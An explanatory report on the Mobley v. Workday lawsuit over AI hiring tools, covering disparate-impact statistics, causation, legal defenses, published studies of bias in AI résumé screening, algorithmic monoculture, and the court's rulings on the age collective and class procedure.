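Mobley's lawyers, Greene and Wiggins (2025), argued in *Reply in Support of Plaintiff Derek Mobley’s Notice of Motion* that qualifications aren't relevant to the disparate impact claim. That is reasonable if it means that applicants can challenge a biased screen without proving they were the best person for each job, but it would go too far to let a statistician ignore qualifications altogether, because unlicensed applicants rejected for nursing jobs would then count as victims of the software.

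The opposite mistake is to control for too much. In the earlier payroll example, the tool favoured applicants who listed a certain program on their résumés, and fewer of the older applicants listed it. An analyst who compares only people who listed the program will find equal rates and report no disparity. But the program caused the entire disparity, and the two sides would be arguing about whether the employer needed it.

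The choice of controls matters because Title VII leaves it to the defendant to justify a requirement. If an expert controls for every requirement in a job posting, applicants in effect lose that protection, because the defendant has not yet had to justify any of them. Licences and work permits seem safe to control for, but Candidate Skills Match labels and Spotlight grades are not, because they are the outputs being challenged. Most listed skills fall in between, and the two sides' experts will probably disagree about them.

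*Expert Witness Considerations* (2025), an article in a labour law journal, notes that defendants also object that statistics deal in averages and support no conclusion about any individual. This is true, but it weakens a disparate impact claim less than most other claims, because disparate impact is a difference between groups. The objection will matter more if the court has to decide which applicants would have got a job and how much money each lost.

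### When the data leave out race, age or disability

To compare groups, an analyst has to know which applicants are in each one. US employers often invite applicants to state their race and sex, but answering is voluntary and the answers belong to the employer.

Strydom (2026) writes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that in May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. The plaintiffs then argued that Workday at least possessed the data, because it is on Workday's servers, but they lost in July. The court found that each customer's data is in a separate, password-protected account that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing. The plaintiffs may therefore have to get complete records from the employers, one at a time.

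Where data on race is missing, analysts can estimate it from surnames and home addresses, using census figures for how common each name is in each group and who lives in each neighbourhood. Random errors in these estimates usually make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose employers select 5% of applicants in group X and 10% in group Y. If a fifth of the people whom the analyst labels X belong to Y, and 5% of those labelled Y belong to X, the measured rates will be 6% and 9.75%, and the ratio between them rises from 0.50 to about 0.62. Errors linked to the job or to where people live could exaggerate a disparity instead.

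Age is easier to estimate because many résumés include a graduation year. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists graduation year among the proxies through which a tool can discriminate, and an expert can also use it to look for that discrimination. Someone who finished a first degree in 1995, as Mobley did, is probably in their early fifties. The method fails for people who studied late, have no degree, or leave the year off, and older applicants have the most reason to leave it off.

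The age collective can't fill the gap by itself. Its members know their ages, but all of them are at least 40, and the plaintiffs also need results for younger people who applied for the same jobs. Grouping everyone aged 40 and over can also hide a disadvantage for the oldest applicants. Suppose employers select 10% of applicants under 40, 11% of 700 applicants aged 40 to 54, and 6% of 300 applicants aged 55 and over. The combined rate for those 40 and over is 9.5%, close to the rate for younger applicants, even though the rate for the oldest group is only 60% of the rate for those under 40. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether such a subgroup can bring a claim based on its own figures.

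Disability is the hardest to measure, because few applicants disclose one and conditions differ so much that an average may mean very little. Asthma, cancer and depression would not affect a résumé or a personality test in the same way. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* describes the ADA as banning unjustified selection criteria that screen out individuals with disabilities, so the Act may require less statistical evidence here. Hughes could therefore try to show that penalising gaps in employment screens out someone with her medical history, without a selection rate for all disabled applicants. She would still need evidence that the software penalised the gaps.

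### The tool or the recruiter

Even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity in rejections that survives all these adjustments, they must still show that Workday's tools caused it. The cause could instead be biased recruiters, or requirements chosen by employers that put one group at a disadvantage. According to Strydom, Lin has left for a later stage the question of whether employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms drive any impact.

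Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the 18 standard deviations measure a difference in outcomes but don't show what caused it. In the Bloomberg case, the magistrate judge recommended against a class partly because the plaintiff couldn't trace the pay difference to the executive she blamed. That recommendation came from another court and concerned human decisions about pay. A difference may be easier to trace to a common piece of software, but someone still has to show the connection.

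The expert's results on grades could help, because no recruiter is involved in producing a grade. Suppose Spotlight gives an A or a B to 60% of group Y and 45% of group X, and recruiters advance 20% of the people with those grades and 2% of the rest. Then 12.8% of Y and 10.1% of X advance, a ratio of 0.79, although the recruiters treat everyone with the same grade alike. If the recruiters instead ignore the grades and advance 10% of everybody, the disparity in grades has no effect on who advances. So the plaintiffs need figures on both who got which grade and how much the grades changed recruiters' decisions. Even then, part of the gap in grades could come from requirements that the employers chose.

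Recruiters could also cancel out a biased grade. Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the algorithms had produced measurable disparities or whether human oversight had mitigated them. The September 2026 figures are relevant to whether the algorithms produced disparities, but they don't settle whether human oversight mitigated them.

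Balanced final hiring might not be enough to defend Workday. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion and 80% of white candidates passed a written test. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates overall, and argued that this made up for the test's unequal results. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the test had still excluded the people who failed it. The precedent fits automatic rejection well, but is a weaker fit for a grade that recruiters can overrule, because an applicant with a D is still under consideration, at least formally.

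Bot Mutiny says Workday's filings dispute causation by citing the plaintiffs' own declarations. These describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. The applicants report being rejected or hearing nothing from both groups. If applicants fare equally badly where the features are off, it is hard to show that the features harmed them.

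The comparison is weaker than it looks, since these applicants joined the case because employers had rejected them. Nearly everything they report will be a rejection or silence, whatever the software did. A tool that halved an applicant's chances from 4% to 2% would raise the rejection rate only from 96% to 98%. But the plaintiffs do have a problem, because fewer than one in five of the employers in their own declarations had a disputed feature switched on. Most of the rejections described there may therefore have nothing to do with Workday's AI. Infobae reports a broader version of this argument, that nobody has shown the tools evaluated most of the applications.

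Selection rates from the same two sets of employers would be far more informative. Suppose a group of employers selected 9% of X and 10% of Y before enabling Spotlight, and 6% and 10% afterwards. If employers that never enabled it stayed at 9% and 10%, the tool would be the most likely cause of the drop. Comparing each employer with its own past removes many of the differences in industry and location that Workday raises. An employer might still change its job requirements or recruiters in the month it enabled Spotlight, but a study like this would do more to settle causation than a larger number of standard deviations.

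The plaintiffs must also identify which practice caused the harm, and Workday says that two different companies built the three tools and trained them on different data. Title VII lets them treat a decision-making process as one practice if they can show that its elements can't be separated for analysis. That seems hard to argue for products that customers can enable one by one, although it might work for the inputs within a single Spotlight grade.

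### Justifying the result

For claims based on race or sex, Workday can still rely on business necessity as a defense if the plaintiffs prove a disparity and its cause. The burden is the same for software as for any other neutral criterion, according to National Law Review.

Workday's public statement that its technology looks only at job qualifications is an early version of this defense. The defense is most convincing when the employer lists a skill that the job clearly needs and the tool finds it on the résumé. It is less convincing when the model infers skills from someone's degree or past employers, or when the listed skill is only a preference. In those cases, Workday would have to justify both the employer's requirement and how its model interprets résumés.

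The usual evidence is a validation study, which tests whether people with higher scores do the job better. Such a study might find that 70% of hires graded A earn good reviews after a year, compared with 50% of those graded C. These studies are hard to do properly for hiring tools, because employers hire few applicants graded D and never find out how the rest would have performed. A grade can also predict performance well for accountants but be useless for warehouse staff, so one study might not cover the range of jobs on the platform.

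Workday's success in the dispute over customer data could work against it here. If it can't freely open its customers' accounts, it may have trouble collecting the performance records that would validate its tools, and would depend on employers to volunteer them. The September motion already includes a challenge to the adequacy of Workday's testing for disparate impact, according to Duane Morris. Workday has withheld its internal bias-testing data from the plaintiffs as privileged.

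Under Title VII, the plaintiffs could still respond by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. For software, that could mean removing an input or changing its weight. If dropping a candidate's location cut the racial disparity in half and left the predictions just as accurate, Workday would have little reason to keep using location. The optional version of Spotlight released in August 2026 allows a comparison, because it grades people for the same jobs by a different method. If it produced smaller disparities, the plaintiffs could cite it as proof that a better design was possible, though Workday would reply that it had already offered customers that alternative.

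On age, Workday has an easier defense, known as a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court accepted this defense in *Smith v. City of Jackson*, where the city had given larger percentage raises to junior police officers, which left older officers worse off. The city wanted to match what neighbouring forces paid for junior posts, and the Court found this reasonable without asking whether the city could have achieved it with less harm to older officers.

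Matching the skills on a résumé to those in a job posting would probably pass that test, even if older applicants list fewer of the newest programs. Marking applicants down for an early graduation year would be much harder to defend, because the year is a strong indication of age and has almost nothing to do with the work.

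## What independent studies of AI screening have found

None of the independent studies described here tested Workday's tools. Hiring systems are often proprietary, so outside researchers can't get the access they need, as Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* explains. Workday did commission an analysis of HiredScore Spotlight, covering its own job applicants, according to its *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*. Independent researchers have mostly tested general-purpose language models by asking them to choose between applicants. Their results show which biases such software can have and how large they can be, but not whether Spotlight or Candidate Skills Match has them.

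### How human employers treat matched résumés

Most of these experiments use a method from labour economics. Researchers send employers made-up applications of equal quality, some with distinctively Black names and others with distinctively white names. Over thousands of applications, other differences average out, so a gap in the replies must come from the names.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, and a high school graduation date that implied an age over 40 lowered it by 0.6 points. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, although some companies favoured men and others women.

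The employers contacted roughly 23% of applicants with Black names and 25% of those with white names. That is a ratio of about 0.92, so as a group they would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. But a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names and expected at most about one of them to have been wrongly identified.

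The researchers also compared the outside suppliers that run employers' hiring websites, which is part of Workday's business. The gaps varied little between suppliers, and the researchers concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. This finding slightly favors the suppliers, but the experiment ended in April 2021, and researchers can't tell from a study of this kind which employers had switched on which features.

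### Race and sex: early and newer models

The best-known AI result comes from a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan. They put 120 first names on 554 real résumés and matched the résumés with 571 job descriptions, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates*. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) reports significant racial and gender bias in the rankings of all three models Wilson and Caliskan tested.

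These models turn each résumé and job description into a long list of numbers, rather than answering questions as a chatbot does, and the résumés whose numbers are closest to the job's rank highest. Wilson and other colleagues later repeated the procedure with résumés that also mentioned clubs associated with a racial group. When white candidates competed with Black ones, white candidates took about 83% of the places in the top tenth. The underlying difference in scores could still be small, because a ranking can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in places. If a hundred résumés score almost the same, slightly higher scores for those with white names are enough to fill the top of the list with white candidates.

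Results differ for newer chat models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models a real job posting and an invented applicant, and asked whether to offer the applicant a phone interview, yes or no. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names were typically Black or white. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1% of the total, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers.

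Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, which is too few to show that AI used to be biased against Black applicants and no longer is. The type of model probably matters as well as its age. Developers train chat models to follow instructions and social norms, and a model built only to measure similarity may have had much less of that training.

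Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied the effect of this later training, known as post-training, in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, and each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés. The résumés explicitly stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. After post-training, the models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. In a choice between two equal candidates, these are splits of about 53 to 47 and 52 to 48. In the ten models the researchers compared before and after post-training, it made both advantages about five times as large and led the models to give far more weight to qualifications.

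Wang and colleagues contrast this with human employers, who gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive replies, but that figure combines experiments from several countries. Kline and colleagues put the gap at about 9% for large American companies, which are a better comparison for Workday's customers. The models still reverse the direction of human bias in this comparison, but the change is much smaller than the 32% figure suggests.

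Results also vary widely between models. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) had several open models choose between an equally qualified man and woman for 332,044 Indian job advertisements. One model picked the woman 1.4% of the time and another 87.3%. A model can also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

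Removing names from applications doesn't reliably hide applicants' backgrounds from AI models. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 résumés without the usual identifying fields and with the same language skills in every version. The models could still identify applicants' sociocultural background from the remaining text about 76% of the time.

These newer results give little direct support to Mobley's race claim or to the sex claim, since most of the gaps favour Black applicants or women. An employer couldn't defend a tool on that basis, though, because Title VII protects applicants of every race and both sexes.

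### Age and disability

The evidence on age is less favourable to the software. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models on jobs in 76 occupations. Each model read a vacancy and two short candidate profiles and chose one person to call back. The researchers varied the graduation year on one profile to make the same candidate appear either under 35 or over 45.

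The finished versions of all ten models chose the older candidate less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Post-training had worsened this bias in eight of the ten.

The human gap of 0.6 points can't be compared directly with these numbers because the scales differ. Employers in the human experiment contacted about a quarter of applicants, while a model that must choose one of two people picks each about half the time. As a share of those rates, the age penalty was about 2.5% for employers and between about 2.4% and 25% for the models. The least biased model was therefore about as biased as the employers, and the most biased was roughly ten times as biased. The AI experiment also left out people aged 36 to 44, which makes a gap easier to find.

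Bone and colleagues used brief profiles instead of full résumés, and models small enough to run on one processor. Their experiment is still the closest thing to independent support for the age claim. Real screening software would also be likely to receive a graduation year. The plaintiffs need this support because their own expert produced no statistics on age.

Wang and colleagues found that models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified candidates without a disability, though the direction of the difference varied between models. The human employers in their comparison gave disabled candidates 41% fewer positive replies. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, found that models favoured people who said they had no disability over both those who disclosed one and those who declined to answer.

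Neither experiment gives much support to Jill Hughes's claim that the software marked her down for signs of illness such as employment gaps, because the researchers tested what happens when a candidate answers a direct question about disability. An experiment comparing résumés that were identical except for an eight-month employment gap would be far more relevant.

### Do recruiters correct a biased recommendation?

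Workday's defense relies heavily on recruiters being able to ignore a grade. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much protection this gives. They recruited 575 people online and kept usable data from 528, covering 1,526 rounds of résumé screening for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

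The AI recommendations were simulated, so the researchers could decide how biased to make them. They based the moderate level of bias on the rankings of real models described above. Because participants had to choose three people, they nearly always chose a majority from one group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Simulated AI advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that participants chose mostly white candidates |
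| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups equally without AI, but reproduced the bias almost exactly when given moderately biased advice. When the advice was completely one-sided, they followed it about nine times in ten. Even participants who rated the advice as poor shifted a long way towards it when it favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference, although few participants were likely to have been professional recruiters.

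The design made the advice easy to follow, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and a participant lost nothing by accepting the recommendations. A recruiter who knows the job and will have to work with the person hired has better reasons to disagree. The researchers also dropped the rounds in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Most of those choices were probably careless, but dropping them also removed some of the choices that went against the advice.

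Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging for Workday. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform: recruiters searching by hand, automatic matching, and a combination. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI-only lists, and lists made with more deliberation were fairer. Recruiters also don't always stop at the top of a ranking. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on smaller applicant pools, which found that people in the bottom half made the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

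These results suggest that human review helps when recruiters have the time and a reason to think for themselves. It is a weaker safeguard when a recruiter has four minutes and a column of grades. Workday's answer that "customers keep full control" is therefore weak unless the company can also show how customers used that control.

### When many employers use the same system

Normally, if one recruiter undervalues a job seeker's résumé, the next may not. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected and eventually learned that all the companies had used the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down. Mobley gives a similar account of his own rejections.

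Researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that it can hurt employers too. Employers can end up with worse hires overall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method, because no one else is likely to catch its mistakes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, hypothesized that the same people are also more likely to fail everywhere when systems are different but share components, such as training data.

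In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people from group X and 1,000 from group Y apply to the same five employers. Each employer interviews 16% of X and 20% of Y. The employers might judge applicants independently, or they might all use one system with the same settings, so that an applicant rejected by one employer is rejected by all five.

| | X: at least one interview | Y: at least one interview | Ratio |
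| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five independent decisions | 58% | 67% | 0.87 |
| One shared system | 16% | 20% | 0.80 |

The employers hold 1,800 interviews in both cases. Most people get at least one when decisions are independent, but with the shared system, 360 people get five each and the other 1,640 get none. Repeated applications also reduce the disparity between the groups when decisions are independent, but not when every employer relies on the same result.

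Bone and colleagues did a similar analysis of their ten models, counting a candidate as excluded if at least nine models chose that person less than half the time. If a coin toss had decided each model's result for each candidate, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual figure was 17.3%, with 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones excluded. Most of the agreement between models probably reflected qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But qualifications can't explain the age difference, because every older candidate had a younger counterpart with the same profile.

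The best field evidence concerns game-based assessments rather than written applications. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, the assessment Mobley mentioned in his earlier complaint. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play short online games, and a model for each position either recommends them or doesn't. On average, the models turned down 41.8% of applications.

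Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were never recommended. If the four decisions had been independent and made at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers emphasise that 4% of those who applied for ten positions were never recommended, which is also far more than chance would predict. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so that 4% is about 20 people. The result for four positions is much firmer because it covers more than 35,000 people.

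The researchers then ran 939 past applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so the system didn't shut anyone out completely. But an applicant would have needed about 25 applications, instead of 10, to be almost certain of one recommendation.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to human and automated screeners at 108 companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues infer that the excess may be a distinctive feature of relying on one supplier. This inference goes a little too far, because the fictitious applications were deliberately similar in quality and gave employers few weak candidates to agree on. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten human recruiters would also tend to reject the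 same weak ones.

The pymetrics records also show how pooled figures can hide disparities. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of positions had a statistically significant gap that failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. These gaps occurred even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds.

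Workday's tools probably produce less correlated results than the shared system in the invented example, because they compare each applicant with a particular job posting and many employers have the AI features switched off. Correlated rejections are also lawful if they happen because the applicant lacks a qualification every employer needs.

### What each design can tell a court

Résumé-swap experiments are good at establishing cause because the researcher changes only one thing. But they mainly detect disparate treatment, which is how Kline and colleagues describe what they measured, and Lin has already removed that kind of discrimination from this case. A name-swap test would miss software that ignores names but disadvantages a group through a proxy. Changing the graduation year is more useful, since the year is a proxy for age.

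A published result for one model is also weak evidence about another company's product. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to showing no significant gap within three years. The experiments on language models are most relevant to the optional version of Spotlight that Workday released in August 2026, and much less relevant to the older grades that nearly all of the case concerns.

A court would learn far more from the same experiment on Workday's software. An expert with access could take real applications, change only the graduation year or add an employment gap, and grade them again, much as Bommasani and colleagues reran past applicants through the pymetrics models. If the grades fell, Workday would find it hard to blame the recruiters. If they didn't, the plaintiffs would lose one explanation for the disparity, but the skills and job requirements could still be causing it.

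The experiment on recruiters undermines any general claim that human review removes bias, but it can't show how a recruiter at Unum or Hewlett Packard used a grade. Employers' records of how often recruiters opened and advanced applications graded C or D would be much better evidence of that.

Field data from a supplier can show actual disparities for each job. But Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predicted performance, so they couldn't tell whether the disparities were justified.

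The comparison with human recruiters is the hardest to apply to the law, because a tool that is less biased than the average recruiter can still have an unlawful disparate impact. Title VII requires the defendant to justify the practice, and showing that people do worse is not enough. The comparison could still help Workday at the last stage of a race or sex claim, if the plaintiffs proposed human screening as the less discriminatory alternative. Workday could then cite the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found.

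## Whether applicants can sue together

Few applicants could afford to prove all this alone. Suppose a biased grade lowered the payroll applicant's chance of an offer from 6% to 4% at each of 20 employers. On average, she would get 0.4 fewer offers. If a job would have paid her $30,000 more than she earned in the meantime, her claim would be worth about $12,000. Neither Title VII nor the ADEA allows damages for emotional distress in a disparate impact case. An expert analysis of the software might cost $1 million. No one would spend that on a $12,000 claim, but if 15,000 people shared the cost, each would pay about $67.

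An applicant who wins can recover her lawyers' fees, which makes individual suits more practical than those figures suggest. But a law firm would have to fund years of work first, and it wouldn't be paid if she lost. A ruling that the applicants can't sue together could therefore end most of the claims before anyone decides whether the tools discriminate.

### Collective actions and class actions

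The ADEA uses the group procedure of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on wages and hours. People who are "similarly situated" can sue together, but each must file a written consent. In a Rule 23 class action, by contrast, everyone who fits the class definition is included automatically once the judge approves the class, even people who have never heard of the case.

| | ADEA collective action | Rule 23 class action |
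| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims in this case | Age, under federal law | Race, sex and disability, and age under California law |
| How people join | They file a consent | They belong automatically |
| Whom the result binds | Only those who joined | Every member, except those who opt out of a class seeking money |
| Main test | Members are alike in a way that matters to deciding their claims | Members share a common question, and the named plaintiffs and their lawyers can represent them properly |
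| Extra test for money claims | None of this kind | Common questions outweigh individual ones, and a class is better than separate suits |
| When the judge examines the evidence closely | After people have joined | Before she approves the class |

Members of a class that seeks only a court order, such as one telling Workday to change its software, generally cannot opt out. A class action therefore covers far more people than a collective, but all of them would lose their claims if Workday won at trial. Someone who did not join the age collective can still sue separately if she files in time.

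### The order of 16 May 2025

Lin approved the age collective using a two-stage test that the Ninth Circuit had described with approval in *Campbell v. City of Los Angeles* (2018). In the first stage, the judge looks mainly at the complaint and asks whether the members are plausibly alike in a way that matters. If they are, the only result is that the plaintiffs can send potential members a court-approved notice. In the second stage, after the two sides have exchanged most of their evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to decertify the collective, and the judge examines much more closely whether the evidence supports keeping it.

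Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on AI, says courts grant the first approval "almost routinely", but it believes Lin's order was the first in the country for a collective alleging age discrimination by hiring AI. A collective can still be broken up at the second stage, as happened in *Campbell*. The plaintiffs in that case were police officers who said their department had an unwritten policy against reporting overtime. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision to break up their collective because they lacked evidence that the policy was department-wide.

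Workday wanted Lin to demand more evidence in the first stage because the parties had already exchanged some. She refused in that day's order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She wrote that a standard that rose with the amount of evidence exchanged would be impossible to apply consistently and would reward a party for withholding documents. She also noted that Workday's evidence consisted of deposition excerpts, four written answers and one declaration.

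Mobley had to identify a single policy that affected everyone in the group. Lin found that the use of Workday's AI recommendation system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" was such a policy. She thought the question of whether that system puts people over 40 at a disadvantage would have the same answer for everyone in the group.

The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Lin gave the last phrase a meaning in three parts:

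- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

She left the lawyers to work out which scores count as a recommendation. The third part could also exclude people whom the software did score. An employer can turn on Candidate Skills Match without adding the result to the recruiter's list, in which case an applicant might have a low score that nobody at the company received. Fetch also fits the definition awkwardly, because it shows recruiters only the people it has picked. The plaintiffs would have to argue that an employer learns something about a person whose name is left off the list.

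Workday objected that its AI features are optional, so no single policy could apply to all its customers. Lin replied that the definition of the group already excludes anyone whose employer had switched the features off, and anyone the software screened only by criteria the employer chose. Workday added that the effects could differ between employers, but Lin thought this was true of nearly every large disparate impact case. She cited *Ellis v. Costco*, a 2012 case about promotions, in which the company's expert had found no sign of discrimination in some regions and the court still accepted a nationwide analysis. But Costco was one company whose top management set its practices, while Workday's customers are separate employers, so the case supports her point less than she suggested.

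Workday also pointed out that Mobley and the four people supporting his motion hadn't met the minimum requirements for some of the jobs, had sometimes left signs of their age off their applications, and had received some interviews or offers. It argued that the collective could include only people who had applied for many jobs, had been qualified for all of them, and had never succeeded.

Lin rejected that limit because applicants don't have to prove they were qualified to open a disparate impact case. Their harm is having to compete on unequal terms, even if they would have lost a fair competition. That harm is enough for someone who wants a court order against the practice and means to apply through Workday again. Qualifications could still matter to a claim for money. Lin suggested that a trial could first decide liability and a possible order for the whole group, and then each person's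 losses.

Workday warned that a notice could invite "hundreds of millions" of people to sue. The estimate didn't account for the limits in the definition of the group, and Lin wrote that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". That reasoning is sound for a notice, but it doesn't explain how a court could calculate the losses of even one million applicants.

### Adding HiredScore to the collective

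Two months later the parties were arguing about which tools the definition covered. HR Dive reports that Workday wanted to limit the collective to people scored by Candidate Skills Match and leave out HiredScore, which it bought later.

On 29 July 2025 Lin included HiredScore's AI features in the scope of the collective. The collective runs to the present day, and she didn't think Workday could put newer features outside the alleged policy by expanding or changing its AI. Workday also said that the scoring algorithms differed so much that the court might need subclasses, or Mobley might be the wrong person to represent people scored by HiredScore. Lin left those questions for the decertification stage, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025).

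The ruling made the collective larger but harder to defend, because the plaintiffs now have to show that three products, two of them built by another company, amount to one policy. People scored by Candidate Skills Match alone would have had one model in common.

### How applicants could join

In May 2025 Lin preferred to notify applicants directly and thought this was probably possible. Workday said that its contracts barred it from accessing applicants' data and that it couldn't tell how old they were. Lin noted that the contracts make an exception for court orders, that Workday could identify a person's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed, and that a graduation year or work history could be used to estimate age. She was willing to consider advertisements only if direct notice failed.

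By August the plan relied on advertisements, and applicants had to identify themselves. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) divides the process into three steps:

1. Applicants fill in an online form, listing every employer to which they have applied through Workday since September 2020.
2. An outside administrator compares those names with a confidential list of employers that used the AI features. People with a match can join the suit.
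3. The lawyers ask the employers whether the AI recommended each person who joined.

Applicants had to type the employers' names from memory because Workday didn't want to publish its customer list. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), Lin accepted that publishing even a general list could harm the company. Since only Workday had asked for this arrangement, she made the company pay to work out which employer each applicant meant. Workday also had to give the administrator a list of common misspellings.

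The plaintiffs had to pay for the advertisements and couldn't place them on Workday's platform, where they would have reached people who were still applying. They planned to use Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Google and X, according to Seyfarth. Lin approved the final plan on 2 December 2025. *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, a February 2026 press release from Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks, gave 7 March 2026 as the last day to join.

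More than 15,000 people signed up, a small share of those who might have qualified. Even if that group numbered only a million, 15,000 would be 1.5% of it. The low share is weak evidence of how many people have a claim, because signing up was demanding. Applicants had to see an advertisement, remember applications from up to five years earlier and agree to let those employers learn their names, which gave anyone still hoping to work for one of them a good reason not to sign up.

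A match in the second step doesn't prove that the AI scored the applicant. The administrator's list covers employers that used a feature at any time between September 2020 and September 2025. If a hospital turned on Spotlight in 2024, a person it rejected in 2021 could pass the check even though no AI processed her application. Lin's plan therefore warned people that they might later have to leave the case, and it required the plaintiffs to prove at the final stage that Workday's AI had not recommended the members. Workday's main argument against the collective is that the plaintiffs haven't proved this.

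### The plaintiffs' lawyers

The motion for a class action was due on 16 January 2026. A week earlier, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for another six months. They said that Workday's documents were late or incomplete and that they had postponed nearly all their depositions. Workday responded by listing what the lawyers had failed to do.

Lin described that record in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers had sent no subpoenas to employers, although they had received a customer list in October and repeatedly said they would need employers' evidence to save the collective. They seemed to have waited months to download whole sets of documents. They had also asked Beeler, the magistrate judge, to make Workday hand over customer data and bias tests, but never filed the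 further arguments she requested. Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

The order matters to absent applicants because lawyers who neglect a class action can lose the claims of people who never chose those lawyers. Rule 23 requires the judge to consider the work the lawyers have done and the resources they will commit. Lin said the conduct of the applicants' lawyers raised "serious questions" about whether they could represent the class or the collective unless they changed their approach or brought in other lawyers. She thought some extension was probably justified because Workday was still producing documents and both sides had expected part of the work to wait for the notice plan.

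The lawyers denied that they had delayed unreasonably. They told Lin that the AARP Foundation and others were in "serious discussions" about joining them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). The press release about the March deadline, issued four weeks later, still listed only two law firms, both from Birmingham, Alabama.

The plaintiffs have since filed a class motion with extensive statistics, giving them a much better record than they had in January. But the delay may have hurt their case. The court didn't rule on the customer data and the bias tests until May 2026, and the plaintiffs lost on both. An earlier ruling might have been just as unfavourable, but it would have left more time to get records from employers. If Lin still doubts the plaintiffs' lawyers, she can require stronger ones to take over instead of refusing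 a class for that reason alone.

### The class motion and Workday's answer

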